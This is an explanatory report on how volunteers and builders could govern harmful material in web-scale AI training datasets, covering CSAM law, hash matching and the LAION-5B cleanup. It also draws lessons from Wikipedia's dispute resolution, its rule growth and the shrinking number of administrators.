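In the United States, it is a crime to knowingly possess child sexual abuse material or to open it to view it. Federal law gives a narrow defence to someone who has fewer than three images and promptly destroys them or reports them to law enforcement. A volunteer who shows the images to another volunteer for a second opinion loses this defence.

Federal law requires online service providers to report CSAM to NCMEC once they know about it, but doesn't require them to search for it. Private individuals generally don't have to report it, although anyone can.

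In the United Kingdom, the Protection of Children Act 1978 bans making and distributing indecent images of children, and courts have treated deliberately downloading an image as making one. Possession is a separate offence. People charged with possession can argue that they had a legitimate reason, or that they received the image unasked and didn't keep it for long, but a volunteer reviewer would need a court to accept that defence. The UK also bans possession of "paedophile manuals," so a text-only corpus can contain illegal material too.

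These laws are poorly suited to web-scale datasets. Thiel told Hendrix that they usually address more intentional conduct, and that nobody was quite sure how they applied to someone with a thousand illegal images among nearly six billion.

The UK has recently made one exception. In a November 2025 House of Lords debate, reproduced in *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (Parallel Parliament, 2025), the government acknowledged that AI developers and safety organisations faced "significant legal jeopardy" if they tested whether a model could produce CSAM. The Crime and Policing Act became law on 29 April 2026, and ministers can now permit relevant organisations to possess tools for generating such images for purposes such as testing, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*. The exception concerns what models can produce and does not permit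 volunteers to look through training data.

### Why open review fails

Wikipedia's patrollers link to bad edits and argue about them in public. If volunteers did the same with child sexual abuse material, every link would lead more people to it.

Even removing the material can publicise it. Maintainers usually keep datasets in version-control software, which records every change. If a new release had 2,000 fewer links than the last, anyone could compare the two and get a list of 2,000 addresses for CSAM. Thiel began the project hoping to find the links and remove them, but couldn't see how to do so without giving people a guide to the images. Any public log of removals would therefore have to omit these links.

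Wikipedia also handles CSAM privately, without its usual series of public warnings. Editors who find it are supposed to email the Wikimedia Foundation instead of posting about it, and the Foundation's paid staff take over. Ordinary deletion isn't enough, because administrators can still see deleted pages. *Oversighters*, a small group of trusted volunteers who have signed a confidentiality agreement, can hide a version of a page from administrators as well.

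A dataset project could copy the private part of this system fairly easily by giving users a confidential address for reports and passing any report about CSAM to a hotline without opening the link. Reports posted in a forum, like those about LAION-5B in 2023, spread the links and may not reach anyone who can act on them. A small research group would find it much harder to match the Foundation's lawyers and paid staff.

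### Hash matching

The main tool that lets a builder remove CSAM without viewing it is *hash matching*, which compares digital fingerprints of files with a list of fingerprints of known illegal files. It works as follows:

1. A trained analyst at an authorised organisation examines an image and confirms that it is CSAM.
2. Software calculates a hash of the image, and the organisation adds the hash to its list.
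3. The organisation shares the list with companies and researchers it has approved.
4. A dataset builder calculates the hash of every image in the dataset in the same way.
5. Software compares the two sets of hashes, and the builder removes and reports any matches.

Three of the main organisations that hold such lists are NCMEC, C3P and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity. They restrict access to the lists, partly because abusers could use a public list to check which of their files the authorities already know about. CARE's *Government to allow testing of AI systems* (2025) describes the IWF as one of the few organisations licensed to search for CSAM online.

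Cryptographic hashes miss resized images, while perceptual hashes, which PhotoDNA uses, sometimes match innocent ones. Thiel's team therefore asked C3P to confirm the matches.

LAION cleaned its dataset by comparing cryptographic hashes, so nobody there had to open a link. It had already calculated hashes for the images on its list in early 2023, to guard against split-view poisoning. It compared them with 16.2 million hashes from the IWF and C3P, plus others from Thiel, and found 2,236 matching links, including all 1,008 that Stanford had confirmed. LAION thinks most of the other 1,228 links were dead.

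LAION released the cleaned dataset, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024, more than eight months after withdrawing the original. To avoid publishing a guide to the illegal images, it also removed about 65 million other links that its filters flagged as suspicious, so anyone comparing the two versions would find the 2,236 links mixed in with tens of millions of others. This solved the problem that had stopped Thiel, and the dataset lost only about 1% of its entries.

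LAION's figure of 2,236 links to CSAM covers only exact copies of images that the partner organisations knew about by July 2024. It could include many dead links and still leave out altered or unknown images. LAION therefore goes too far when it calls the figure an upper limit and says that it refutes claims that there were many thousands.

### Two later cases

In 2025, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) found a much higher concentration of CSAM in NudeNet, a dataset of more than 700,000 images that researchers use to build nudity detectors. Its report, *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*, lists nearly 680 images, about one in 1,000, that C3P knew or suspected were CSAM or other harmful material involving minors. More than 120 showed victims C3P had already identified.

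The NudeNet dataset had been available for download since June 2019, and C3P found more than 250 academic works that had cited it, used it or used a classifier trained on it. Having many users didn't protect it. Some may have seen the images without reporting them, and others may never have looked. The hosting site removed the images after C3P sent it a notice. C3P hadn't looked for previously unknown CSAM, so the dataset may have contained more.

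Amazon found suspected CSAM on a far larger scale, reporting hundreds of thousands of items from its AI training data to NCMEC in 2025, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation. Amazon removed the items before training its models. All the reports came from hash matches with known material, but Amazon deliberately set its matching threshold low enough to produce many false positives, so the reports don't show how much CSAM the data contained.

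A low threshold is fine for removing images but works badly for reporting. NCMEC complained that Amazon had given it almost no information about where the images came from, so investigators could do nothing with the reports. Amazon replied that it didn't have this information because of how it had sourced the data. Other companies sent NCMEC only a handful of reports from their AI work, but those reports had more detail.

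Open datasets such as LAION-5B and FineWeb record the web address of each item, so their maintainers could tell a hotline exactly where to find illegal material. Text corpora can use hash lists too, because the IWF also supplies hashes of web addresses.

### Images that no list contains

Hash matching can't find a new image, because no analyst has examined it and added it to a list. AI image generators have made this a bigger problem. The IWF found 6,310 AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025 (Pandey, 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*).

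Classifiers can estimate whether an unfamiliar image is CSAM. In November 2026 OpenAI released one, developed with NCMEC's help, that is free to organisations OpenAI approves. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that human reviewers at fal, an early partner, confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as new CSAM.

Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, point out that the main signal in OpenAI's classifier caught about 61% of the CSAM images tagged as showing Black children, against 85–90% for the other racial groups that OpenAI reported. They credit OpenAI for publishing the figures, since other developers of such classifiers don't, which makes it impossible to know whether those classifiers do better.

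The 72% figure probably wouldn't hold for a web corpus, where CSAM is much rarer. False alarms would far outnumber real finds, as with poisoned pages. A classifier that wrongly flagged one innocent image in 10,000 would flag about 585,000 innocent images in LAION-5B, far more than the 2,236 links LAION removed.

A builder could delete flagged images without anyone viewing them, but somebody would have to look at the images to send useful reports to the police, and volunteers can't do that. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) explains that OpenAI approves only organisations with a way to review flagged content and report it to NCMEC. ROOST makes free software for both tasks, which helps small organisations with the cost, but they still need trained reviewers.

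### What the work does to reviewers

The work is hard to bear even when a reviewer has permission to look. Spence, Harrison and colleagues (2023) interviewed 11 people from eight countries who had handled CSAM as full-time moderators for companies or specialist hotlines, in *Content Moderators’ Strategies for Coping with the Stress of Moderating Content Online*.

The moderators relied most on their colleagues for support. Confidentiality agreements left them unsure what they could tell anyone else, and many thought friends and family didn't want to hear about the job. Some kept quiet because they feared traumatising the listener. They worried about traumatising therapists too, so they wanted one with experience of helping people exposed to CSAM. They also preferred employers to make therapy mandatory.

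Several had ways of keeping the job out of their home lives, such as stopping half an hour before leaving the building or using the commute to switch off. Knowing that their work mattered helped them, but most never heard what happened to the cases they had passed on.

The study doesn't show how many moderators the work harms. Its 11 participants volunteered to be interviewed and could talk about how they coped, so it probably missed people who had coped badly. Spence and colleagues cite research on police investigators and others who see such material, which found higher rates of secondary traumatic stress, the distress that comes from exposure to other people's trauma.

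Volunteers would lack most of what these moderators depended on. Someone reviewing images alone at home can't leave the work at an office or turn to a colleague nearby, and an open project is unlikely to pay for a specialist therapist. This is a separate problem from ordinary burnout, and taking turns or recruiting more volunteers would expose more people to the images. Good tools can reduce what reviewers see, and the moderators valued them, but a volunteer project's best protection is to leave the material to specialists.

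### Personal data and copyright

Most complaints about a dataset involve material that is legal to view. Someone may find their home address in a corpus, or an author may find the full text of their book. A volunteer can open the page identified in the complaint, check the claim and ask a colleague about a doubtful case, as on Wikipedia.

While cleaning its dataset, LAION dealt with both suspected CSAM and legal images that raised privacy concerns. Human Rights Watch, a campaign group, sent it 399 links to images that might reveal private information about children but weren't illegal. LAION checked these links, which it had not done with the suspected CSAM, and could confirm only some of the reports. It still removed every listed link it found in the dataset.

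People in the European Union can also have a legal right to make an organisation erase their personal data. The same rule applied to the CSAM in LAION-5B. After talking to Hamburg's data protection commissioner, LAION (2023) said that data protection law required it to delete the material immediately.

US copyright law gives websites a standard takedown procedure. The owner of a work sends the host a notice that identifies the work and where it appears. The host takes the material down, and the uploader can object. Volunteers could check that a notice identifies the right page and that the sender seems to own the work, but they would need a lawyer for disputed cases.

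Takedown requests help only people who know that their material is in the dataset. Most people whose pages Common Crawl has copied don't know, and nearly everything they wrote is under copyright. Takedown requests can therefore satisfy the owners who object, but they can't settle whether builders may use everyone else's work. Volunteers also have to be careful with privacy complaints, because publicly discussing somebody's leaked address spreads it further. A project could publish that it had removed an item and why, without identifying the item.

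### Copies already downloaded

LAION withdrew its list, but it couldn't delete the copies on other people's computers or the images they had already downloaded. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* points out that an open dataset is hard to clean when no central authority hosts the data. Some downloaded copies may contain illegal images that the original sites have since removed.

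Stanford therefore wanted anyone who had built a training set from LAION-5B to delete it or get help cleaning it, according to Fortune (2023). These people can now clean their copies more safely by comparing them with Re-LAION-5B and deleting every entry missing from it, without learning which entries were illegal. But LAION can only urge them to do this, and anyone who hasn't heard about the problem will keep the old version.

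LAION now asks people for their affiliation before they can download the new datasets. A maintainer with a list of downloaders could at least contact them when something goes wrong, but the list wouldn't include anyone who got the data from a friend or from a derived dataset.

Models trained on the old data are also still in use. Thiel estimated that thousands of models derive from Stable Diffusion 1.5, and wanted websites to stop distributing versions without safeguards. Tech Times UK's *Grok Allegedly Trained on Child Abuse Images* (2026) describes a lawsuit filed on 26 August 2026 against xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok. An abuse survivor alleges that xAI trained Grok on images of her abuse, and that these could keep shaping what it produces after xAI has deleted the files. These are only allegations, but if they are true, neither a volunteer's report nor a perfect hash list could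 undo the harm after training.

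## Who decides what counts as harmful, and how do disputes move upward?

The law settles whether a dataset may contain child sexual abuse material. The people who run a dataset have to decide for themselves what to do about harmful material that is lawful, and others will disagree with them. Wikipedia's editors have handled disagreements for 25 years by escalating hard cases and writing rules so that they don't have to repeat the same argument. Over the years this produces *rule growth*, a build-up of written policies and procedures.

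### How a dispute climbs

When two Wikipedia editors disagree over whether a blog post is a good enough source for a claim about a politician, they argue first on the article's talk page, usually by linking to the site's policies. Britta Gustafson, who has edited Wikipedia since its first year, wrote for Techdirt in July 2026 that the best way to resolve a content dispute is to bring good sources and the relevant rules, stay calm, and "escalate one step at a time."

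The next step depends on whether the problem is somebody's behaviour or the text. If one editor keeps restoring the claim or insults the other, people can issue the same numbered warnings that vandals get, then complain on the Administrators' Incident Noticeboard, a public page where administrators discuss reports and decide whether to block someone. Cases that administrators can't settle go to the Arbitration Committee, a panel of elected volunteers. The Wikimedia Foundation's paid staff deal mostly with legal matters, and few of those reach them. In one reporting period the Foundation received 11 copyright takedown notices, granted one, and credited volunteers with keeping the number low.

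The higher steps are much slower than reverting vandalism, which usually takes minutes. Barkeep49 (2025), in *Analyzing commonalities of some contentious topics*, examined 173 requests for Arbitration Enforcement, where administrators apply the committee's special restrictions on subjects that attract constant trouble. Administrators closed these requests between 1 January and 16 December 2024, taking a median of five days and at most 30. Nearly half concerned the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, but those took no longer than the rest. Administrators struggled when they had to judge more than two people at once, as in three of the year's five slowest cases. They seem to have settled two of those three only by focusing on one or two editors and treating the others as a group.

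In a Wikimedia Foundation survey of just over 100 editors, only 27% were happy with how the incidents noticeboard handled conflicts (Zarasophos, 2018, *Admin reports board under criticism*). The survey was small and may have attracted people with a grievance. After January 2008, the Arbitration Committee opened fewer cases each month and took longer to decide them, according to Lord Roem (2011) in *Arbitration Committee hearing fewer cases; longer decision times*.

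None of these people has special authority over what an article says. If the two editors behave well and still disagree about the blog post, they can open a Request for Comment (RfC), which invites other editors to join the discussion. An uninvolved editor then reads the discussion and declares the outcome. About a third of the RfCs in an eight-year study never reached a resolution, partly because of excessive bickering and poorly worded arguments, according to MIT CSAIL's *Why some Wikipedia disputes go unresolved*.

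Disputes about harmful text in a corpus are nearly always about content rather than conduct, because the project can't warn or block the author of a crawled page. A dataset project would therefore depend on something like Wikipedia's request for comment (RfC), and should expect many of these discussions to end without an answer. An unresolved RfC usually leaves a Wikipedia article as it was. An unresolved discussion about a dataset would likewise leave the existing filter in place, so whoever set up the filter would win by default.

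### How the rules multiply

Researchers noticed early on that Wikipedia was accumulating rules. In *Don't look now, but we've created a bureaucracy*, Butler, Joyce and Pike (2008) measured the growing complexity of its policies by comparing the word counts of their first and latest versions. In *Wikipedia and Rules Proliferation*, the law professor Eric Goldman (2009) called this growth in rules a dramatic example of something that also happens to legislation, such as the US Copyright Act.

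*Wikipedian Self-Governance in Action* (Beschastnikh, Kriplean and McDonald, 2008) counted 38 official Wikipedia policies and 189 less formal guidelines. A later count, quoted in ArtsJournal's *Wikipedia Has Been Ensnared By Bureaucracy*, found more than 50 policies totaling close to 150,000 words, and more than 1,200 essays commenting on the rules. The counts may not use the same definitions, but nobody joining today could be expected to read all of that.

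Beschastnikh and colleagues studied how Wikipedia editors used the rules. They counted every link from an article's talk page to a policy or guideline, up to November 2006, as a citation. Citations grew faster than talk-page edits, and the four most popular rules received 40% of them. Ordinary registered users had overtaken administrators in total citations. In an average week, more than 10% of the people citing a rule had never done so before, and about 45% of these newcomers' citations were to the five most popular rules.

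The researchers concluded that Wikipedia's government was open to newcomers in practice. That seems generous, because linking to a rule in an argument gives a person no say in writing it. Their evidence is stronger on why editors want rules. The policy against original research began as a message from Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales in 2003 and became the second most cited policy. The policy on biographies of living people spread quickly after newspapers reported a false article about the journalist John Seigenthaler. Rules can also change behaviour. Beschastnikh and colleagues cite an earlier study in which reverts fell by half in the months after Wikipedia limited how often one person could revert the same page.

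Changing a rule is harder than adding one. *The Evolution and Consequences of Peer Producing Wikipedia's Rules* (Keegan and Fiesler, 2017) analysed 725,000 revisions to 2,012 pages that contained or discussed rules. Editors were still making rules more than a decade after Wikipedia began, but they revised rules less often and discussed them more. Older rules were longer, got more attention and had become less flexible.

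Editors of five language editions of Wikipedia wrote between 50% and 80% of their rules in the first five years of a period of nearly 20, according to the Community Data Science Collective's *Replication data release for examining how rules and rule-making across Wikipedias evolve*. People who join a dataset project early would therefore probably write most of the rules that later volunteers have to follow. The five editions' rules also overlapped less over time, which suggests that communities adapt a shared set of principles to their own needs.

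Lodewijk (2026), who has edited Dutch Wikipedia since 2005, reports in *We need to innovate with Wikimedia decision-making* that its editors can add a rule for a new problem, but that attempts to seriously rewrite the rules have mostly failed. Lodewijk puts much of the blame on the RfC, because editors use one discussion to generate ideas, refine the wording, measure support, change minds and make the result legitimate. This is one editor's opinion, and Lodewijk isn't sure how far the Dutch experience applies elsewhere, but it fits the statistics.

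### Wikipedia's rule on AI-written text

Deleting an article from English Wikipedia ordinarily takes a seven-day discussion. In August 2025, editors agreed that administrators could skip the discussion for the most obvious machine-written articles, such as those that still contain a chatbot's "Here is your article about", according to heise online's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy*. An editor explained in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* that people could generate bogus content quickly, so editors needed to be able to delete it just as quickly.

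On 24 November 2025 Wikipedia's editors adopted a guideline against using large language models to write new articles from scratch (quoted in Willison 2025). The guideline didn't cover using a model to rewrite existing articles, and many editors regarded it as a placeholder. In a discussion that December, editors agreed they needed something broader but couldn't agree on the wording. Meanwhile, administrators were receiving more and more complaints about AI text, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*.

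On 15 March 2026 the editors began discussing a narrower proposal. Its author, Ilyas Lebleu, was particularly worried about AI agents, which "can just run wild 24 hours per day" (quoted in Adair, 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*). The discussion closed five days later with overwhelming support. Counts of the vote range from 40–2, reported by Quartz, to 44–2.

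Five days is very fast for a major rule. The editors had already agreed in December that they wanted one, so in March they only had to agree on the text. If Lodewijk is right about what goes wrong with RfCs, splitting the question this way probably helped. A dataset project could do the same by first deciding whether to remove some kind of material, and then how to define it. But a few dozen people made the decision for everyone who edits English Wikipedia.

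A Wikipedia guideline now prohibits using large language models to generate or rewrite article content. Editors may still accept a model's suggestions for improving their own writing, after checking them, and may use a model to translate articles from other Wikipedias under separate guidance. Under the guideline, editors need more evidence than style before they punish anyone, because some people naturally write like a language model. David Lovett, another editor, told Adair that the rule wasn't strict enough.

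By June 2026 Wikipedia's editors had added a further guideline, on presumptive removal of AI-generated content, to deal with the backlog. Once editors have established that someone has a history of using AI, they may revert that person's similar edits without reviewing each one, but should link to the discussion that justified the removal. Articles that the person wrote alone can go through a special deletion process, in which an uninvolved administrator checks the case if nobody objects within five days. Anyone can reverse a removal if they first check the text and its sources and take responsibility for them.

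Wikipedia's editors added these rules quickly, each one filling a gap left by the last. They wrote them to protect the encyclopedia's accuracy, not to keep harmful material away from readers. Still, presumptive removal may be the part of Wikipedia's rulebook that suits a web corpus best. Volunteers could show in a public discussion that a website had published a lot of racist abuse, and the dataset's builders could then drop all its similar pages without anyone reading them. Anyone who wanted a page back would have to read it and vouch for it. The website's owner would rarely know about the removal, so most appeals would have to come from other volunteers or from people who use the dataset.

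### What filters already decide

For years, dataset builders have decided what counts as harmful, mostly without asking anyone else. In a well-known example, Google built its C4 corpus by cleaning up a snapshot of Common Crawl, and dropped every page that contained any word from a public list of obscene and otherwise "bad" words.

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and colleagues examined what the word list had removed. They used software to sort 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 groups of similar pages. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were mainly sexual. Others covered science, medicine, law and politics. Pages that mentioned gay or lesbian people were among the most likely to be removed. The researchers also used software to estimate each page's dialect, and found that the list had removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned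 English, compared with about 6% in White-aligned English. These percentages are rough because the dialects are estimates, but the gap is too big to be a labelling error.

This could happen without anyone at Google disliking these groups. The word list was an easy substitute for a judgement about harm that nobody had written down, so nobody could check the list against it. Builders have learned from this, and Hugging Face left toxicity classifiers out of FineWeb for a related reason. But leaving a filter out is also disputed, because more abuse stays in the data.

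More recent filters are much more precise. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology from the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. A keyword list flagged suspicious documents and a trained classifier then judged them, a kind of escalation inside the software. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The models resisted learning the missing material through as many as 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of it, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

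This is good evidence that filtering can work for a narrow, well-defined subject, particularly for open models, whose users can train away any refusals added later. The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. The result also doesn't settle where to draw the line. A legitimate researcher who studies the same pathogens gets a less useful model, and a vote among volunteers is a poor way to weigh that loss against the risk of an attack. Specialists would have to do most of the work, and, as with links to illegal images, they couldn't publish a complete list of what they had removed.

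### The case for volunteers

Volunteers have more to offer on racist language, sexual content or religious insults, where no expert has the final answer. They would mainly add a public reason for each kind of removal. If C4's builders had openly proposed dropping every page with a listed word, a nurse or a gay teenager might have quickly pointed out that this would remove medical pages and pages about gay people. Instead, researchers discovered the problem after people had trained models on the corpus.

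Volunteers could also hear appeals. A builder working alone has little reason to reopen a decision about a small group of pages that barely affects test scores, but someone from the community that wrote those pages may care a great deal.

Language may be the strongest argument for letting communities write their own rules. An English word list translated into Polish or Hindi will miss local insults and catch harmless words, and a research team with no native speakers won't notice either mistake. The drift between Wikipedia's language editions suggests that communities would use that freedom. Lodewijk also thinks that Wikipedians deliberate well when they take part, and points to research in which their policy discussions stayed close to arguments and shared principles.

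### The case against

Most people don't take part in RfCs. Lodewijk says 150 participants count as a meaningful turnout on English Wikipedia and 50 on Dutch. Anyone new to a discussion has to read a lot to catch up, which favours a small circle of enthusiasts. On a small wiki, a handful of regulars may be the whole community, and every proposal for change sounds to them like criticism of something they built. *The Relational Origins of Rules in Online Communities* (2025) cites several studies that found other wikis added rules and became more closed to newcomers as they grew. Strict rules can also drive newcomers away.

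A dataset in a smaller language, where outside builders most need local knowledge, would have the same problem. Five people might end up defining religious insult for all the speakers of that language, and their definition would affect every model trained on the data.

People would also campaign to influence rules about harm. Wikipedia forbids *canvassing*, which means selectively inviting people who will take one's side, and in 2026 it banned its co-founder Larry Sanger, partly for doing this outside the site. Gustafson defends the ban by arguing that open discussion on the site gives all editors an equal chance to take part and lets them check one another's records for bias. A new dataset project would have no such records, and an organised group might take it over.

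The largest problem is the number of documents. If people disputed only one FineWeb page in a million, there would be about 24,500 disputes. Wikipedia administrators would need about 140 years to resolve them at the rate they closed Arbitration Enforcement requests in 2024. Volunteers could not argue over individual pages as Wikipedians do over articles, so they could only settle the rules and leave software to apply them.

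### Turning a written rule into a filter

An invented rule on racist abuse shows how this could work. It might tell reviewers to remove pages whose main purpose is to insult people because of their race, but to keep news reports, court records, history and fiction that quote such insults, and pages where members of a group use a slur among themselves. The project could then turn the rule into a filter in stages:

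1. Volunteers label a few thousand pages under the rule, with three people reading each page separately.
2. They look at the pages where they disagreed. If the wording caused the disagreement, they change the wording and label those pages again.
3. The builders train a classifier on most of the labels, or give a language model the rule along with some examples. They keep the remaining labels to test it.
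4. They publish the share of pages that the filter would remove, and its error rate, for each language, dialect and subject.
5. They record which version of the rule led to each removal, so that people can appeal.
6. Volunteers decide the appeals. If many appeals about the same kind of page succeed, they amend the rule and the builders run the filter again.

The Dolma 3 builders did something like the first three steps to remove private PDFs, though they had no public appeals.

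Checking the results would take little work. If the filter removed 1% of FineWeb, or 245 million pages, volunteers could read a random sample of 1,000 in a little over eight hours at 30 seconds each. If 100 of those had been wrongly removed, the error rate among all the removed pages would be about 10%, give or take two percentage points. A corpus ten times the size would need no more reading. Random sampling works here because a bad filter makes many mistakes. A dialect that makes up a tiny share of the corpus would need its own sample, because its errors would barely affect the overall rate.

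The classifier's threshold would need public discussion too, because it determines how many harmless pages the filter removes along with the abusive ones. Volunteers would need examples to choose a threshold, so they could look at the pages just above and below three or four possible thresholds and say which threshold they would accept.

Some rules can't become filters. Wikipedia's guideline on AI text requires evidence beyond writing style before anyone is punished, so a program that saw only the text couldn't follow it. Software also tends to enforce whatever is easiest to detect. Beschastnikh and colleagues found that the most cited rule on Wikipedia was the one asking people to sign their comments, because a popular editing tool linked to it automatically whenever it found an unsigned one. They thought software could enforce the limit on reverts, but that strict enforcement would cause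 problems in many cases. A dataset project could end up with a thorough ban on swear words and hardly any action against polite racism, even if its members cared far more about the racism.

Wikipedia can show readers only one version of an article, so its editors have to reach some sort of agreement. A dataset has the advantage that its maintainers could keep the disputed pages, attach the volunteers' labels, and let each builder choose which to leave out. Someone training a model for children's stories could drop everything labelled sexual or violent, while someone building a tool to detect hate speech would want to keep the abuse. Most builders would probably still download whichever version was listed first, so people would go on arguing about the default. Labels on dangerous biology would make the worst material easy to find, so those pages would have to come out before release.

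## Why do volunteer moderators quit, and who replaces them?

Volunteer moderators mostly quit because they run out of time or fall out with one another. Most of the largest Wikipedias are losing administrators, mainly because too few people replace those who leave. A dataset project would probably find recruiting even harder, because Wikipedia's moderators start out as people who like working on an encyclopedia, and a crawled corpus offers nothing similar to draw people in.

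### Time and quarrels

Schöpke-Gonzalez, Atreja and colleagues (2022), in *Why do volunteer content moderators quit?*, surveyed moderators of Facebook groups and of subreddits, the separate communities on the discussion site Reddit. The moderators' distress came from struggles with other moderators, harmful behaviour by team leaders, and too little time. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) gives lack of time and struggles with fellow moderators as the two main reasons moderators quit.

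*Volunteer content moderators are likely to experience burnout, new study suggests* (University of Michigan School of Information, 2023), a summary from the researchers' own university, also lists daily exposure to toxic behaviour as a cause of burnout. But volunteers seem less likely than paid moderators to leave because of traumatic material. A survey like this can't show whether conflict or lack of time came first, since someone who no longer gets on with the team may start to feel they have no time for moderating.

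Konieczny (2018), in *Volunteer Retention, Burnout and Dropout in Online Voluntary Organizations*, surveyed over 100 of the English Wikipedia editors with the most edits and found that conflict between people was a major, understudied reason for editing less or quitting. That sample is small, and people with that many edits have usually put up with a lot already.

The teenagers interviewed for *It's Great Because It's Ran By Us* (2025) moderate communities on the chat platform Discord. They talked most often about the difficulty of balancing moderation with the rest of their lives, followed by harmful content. Some senior moderators had coped by moving to higher-level roles that took less time, which presumably leaves the daily work to people with less experience.

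Most research on helping moderators has tried to make toxic posts easier to detect or less distressing to assess. Schöpke-Gonzalez and colleagues think moderators may also need help with conflicts inside their own teams. Software can at least reduce conflict with users. *AppealMod* (2023) describes a tool for Reddit moderators, who often face abuse from people angry about their decisions. The tool requires anyone appealing a ban to supply extra information before a moderator sees the appeal.

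In a four-month trial of AppealMod in a community of over 29 million users, moderators looked at 30% of the appeals and less than 10% of the abusively worded ones. They granted about as many appeals as in the control group, so most of the users who gave up on their appeals probably had a weak case. A dataset project that hears appeals could adopt the same process with little effort.

### Administrators who stay

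Wikipedia's administrators seem much more settled. In late 2024 Asikin-Garmager and colleagues, who work at the Wikimedia Foundation, invited all 1,285 administrators of six Wikipedias to take a survey, and 805 responded. Most (86.9%) said they rarely or never considered quitting, and about three-quarters expected to be administrators two years later.

Nearly all of the administrators (95.8%) had experienced conflict with other people on the site, 68.7% reported abuse or harassment, and more than a third struggled to balance the role with outside responsibilities. So conflict alone doesn't drive most administrators out. It may help that they can turn to written rules, noticeboards and an elected committee, whereas social media platforms rarely offer moderators formal mediation.

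Even so, the largest Wikipedias are running short of administrators. Between 2018 and 2025, the average number of administrators active each month fell in 14 of the 21 Wikipedias with the most active administrators, including the English, German, French, Spanish and Japanese editions. Among all 284 Wikipedias in the study, the number rose in about half and stayed level in another third. The researchers counted administrators as active in a given month if they took at least one administrative action, such as blocking a user or deleting a page.

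The number of administrators who lost or gave up their rights each year stayed fairly steady in those 14 editions, but in ten of them too few new administrators joined to replace those who left. For example, if a wiki has 100 administrators and eight leave every year, but the number joining falls from eight a year to three, the wiki will have 50 administrators after ten years.

Either more recruits or fewer departures would stop such a decline. Asikin-Garmager and colleagues favour recruitment because communities can do little about many departures, such as when a change in someone's life takes away their free time. That is fair, but former administrators also mentioned conflict and burnout, which a community can do something about. One former French administrator felt guilty about doing too little and thought it irresponsible to stay. The community could have told them that a few hours a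 month was enough.

### Why so few people step forward

Many Wikipedias have plenty of editors who are eligible to become administrators. English Wikipedia had 838 administrators and 4,884 other editors who met the formal requirements, and Spanish Wikipedia had 56 administrators and 13,694 eligible editors. Indonesian Wikipedia was the exception, with 47 administrators and 24 eligible editors.

The researchers surveyed 2,244 of these eligible editors. On English Wikipedia, 62.7% had little or no interest in the job. Across the six wikis, the most common reasons for lack of interest were preferring to edit (66.2%), the time the job takes (54.7%) and worries about conflict with other editors (34.7%).

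Candidates for administrator also have to answer other editors' questions in a public discussion or vote, and usually need about two-thirds support. Over half of current administrators thought becoming one was too hard, and a former English administrator called the process "the worst week of my life." But few of the editors uninterested in the role gave the process as their reason, so making it kinder would probably help less than its reputation suggests.

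Spanish Wikipedia's problem may be easier to fix. About half of the eligible editors who responded were at least somewhat interested in becoming administrators, but 79% knew little or nothing about how to apply. Portuguese Wikipedia lets people try a small part of the job first as rollbackers, who have fewer powers than administrators but can block new accounts for vandalism for up to 24 hours. A dataset project could let newcomers label pages first, then review appeals, and only later give them the power to remove whole websites.

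### What the administrator survey misses

The survey included only current administrators. If unhappy administrators leave and contented ones stay, a survey at any moment will find mostly contented people, even if many have left over the years. Asikin-Garmager and colleagues acknowledge this *survivor bias*. They also think some administrators may not have wanted to admit that they were considering leaving.

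Even if all 480 administrators who didn't respond often thought about quitting, roughly half of all administrators in the six editions would still rarely or never think about it. The limited evidence from people who had already left is a bigger gap. The researchers interviewed only seven former administrators and got no replies from any who had completely stopped taking part. To avoid harm, they didn't contact anyone whom Wikipedia had blocked.

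The Facebook and Reddit survey probably has the opposite bias, because it was about quitting and may have attracted people with a bad experience to describe. Researchers would have to follow a group of moderators from their first day to learn how often conflict makes them quit.

The Wikipedia logs don't depend on who chooses to answer a survey, but they record a departure only when somebody loses administrator rights, which some Wikipedias grant indefinitely. An exhausted administrator who stops working may therefore not appear as a departure for a long time, if ever, and one who goes from 200 actions a month to one still counts as active. Some of what looks like poor recruitment could be burnout that the logs don't show.

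The study's figures on workload are hard to interpret. On English Wikipedia, administrative actions doubled from about 103,000 a month in 2018 to 210,000 in 2024 while the number of active administrators fell, which suggests more work for each person. But actions rose nearly fourteenfold on Spanish Wikipedia and fell by more than 80% on German Wikipedia, and changes that large probably come from bots or mass clean-ups. Actions fell on eight of the 14 Wikipedias that were losing administrators, so the remaining administrators may have been doing less work or leaving more of it undone.

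### How quality control drives newcomers away

Most future administrators start as newcomers. In 11 of the 14 Wikipedias that lost active administrators, the average number of editors also fell between 2018 and 2024. On English Wikipedia, it dropped from about 135,000 a month to 124,000.

*The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues, 2013) traced part of Wikipedia's loss of newcomers to the tools and procedures that editors had built to control quality after a huge growth in participation. These made the site more restrictive, and fewer newcomers stayed. The paper also found that the rules had become harder to change, especially for newcomers, who were most affected by the new system.

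With Huggle's one-click reverts and prewritten warnings, a beginner who made an honest mistake may get the same treatment as a vandal. The beginner's account also looks suspicious simply because it is new.

The tools save a great deal of work, and a site that left vandalism up would lose people too. Halfaker and colleagues' results don't mean that Wikipedia would have done better without the tools. But the tools save work immediately, while the loss of people who would have become patrollers shows up years later. Time to revert, the usual measure of success, doesn't measure that loss.

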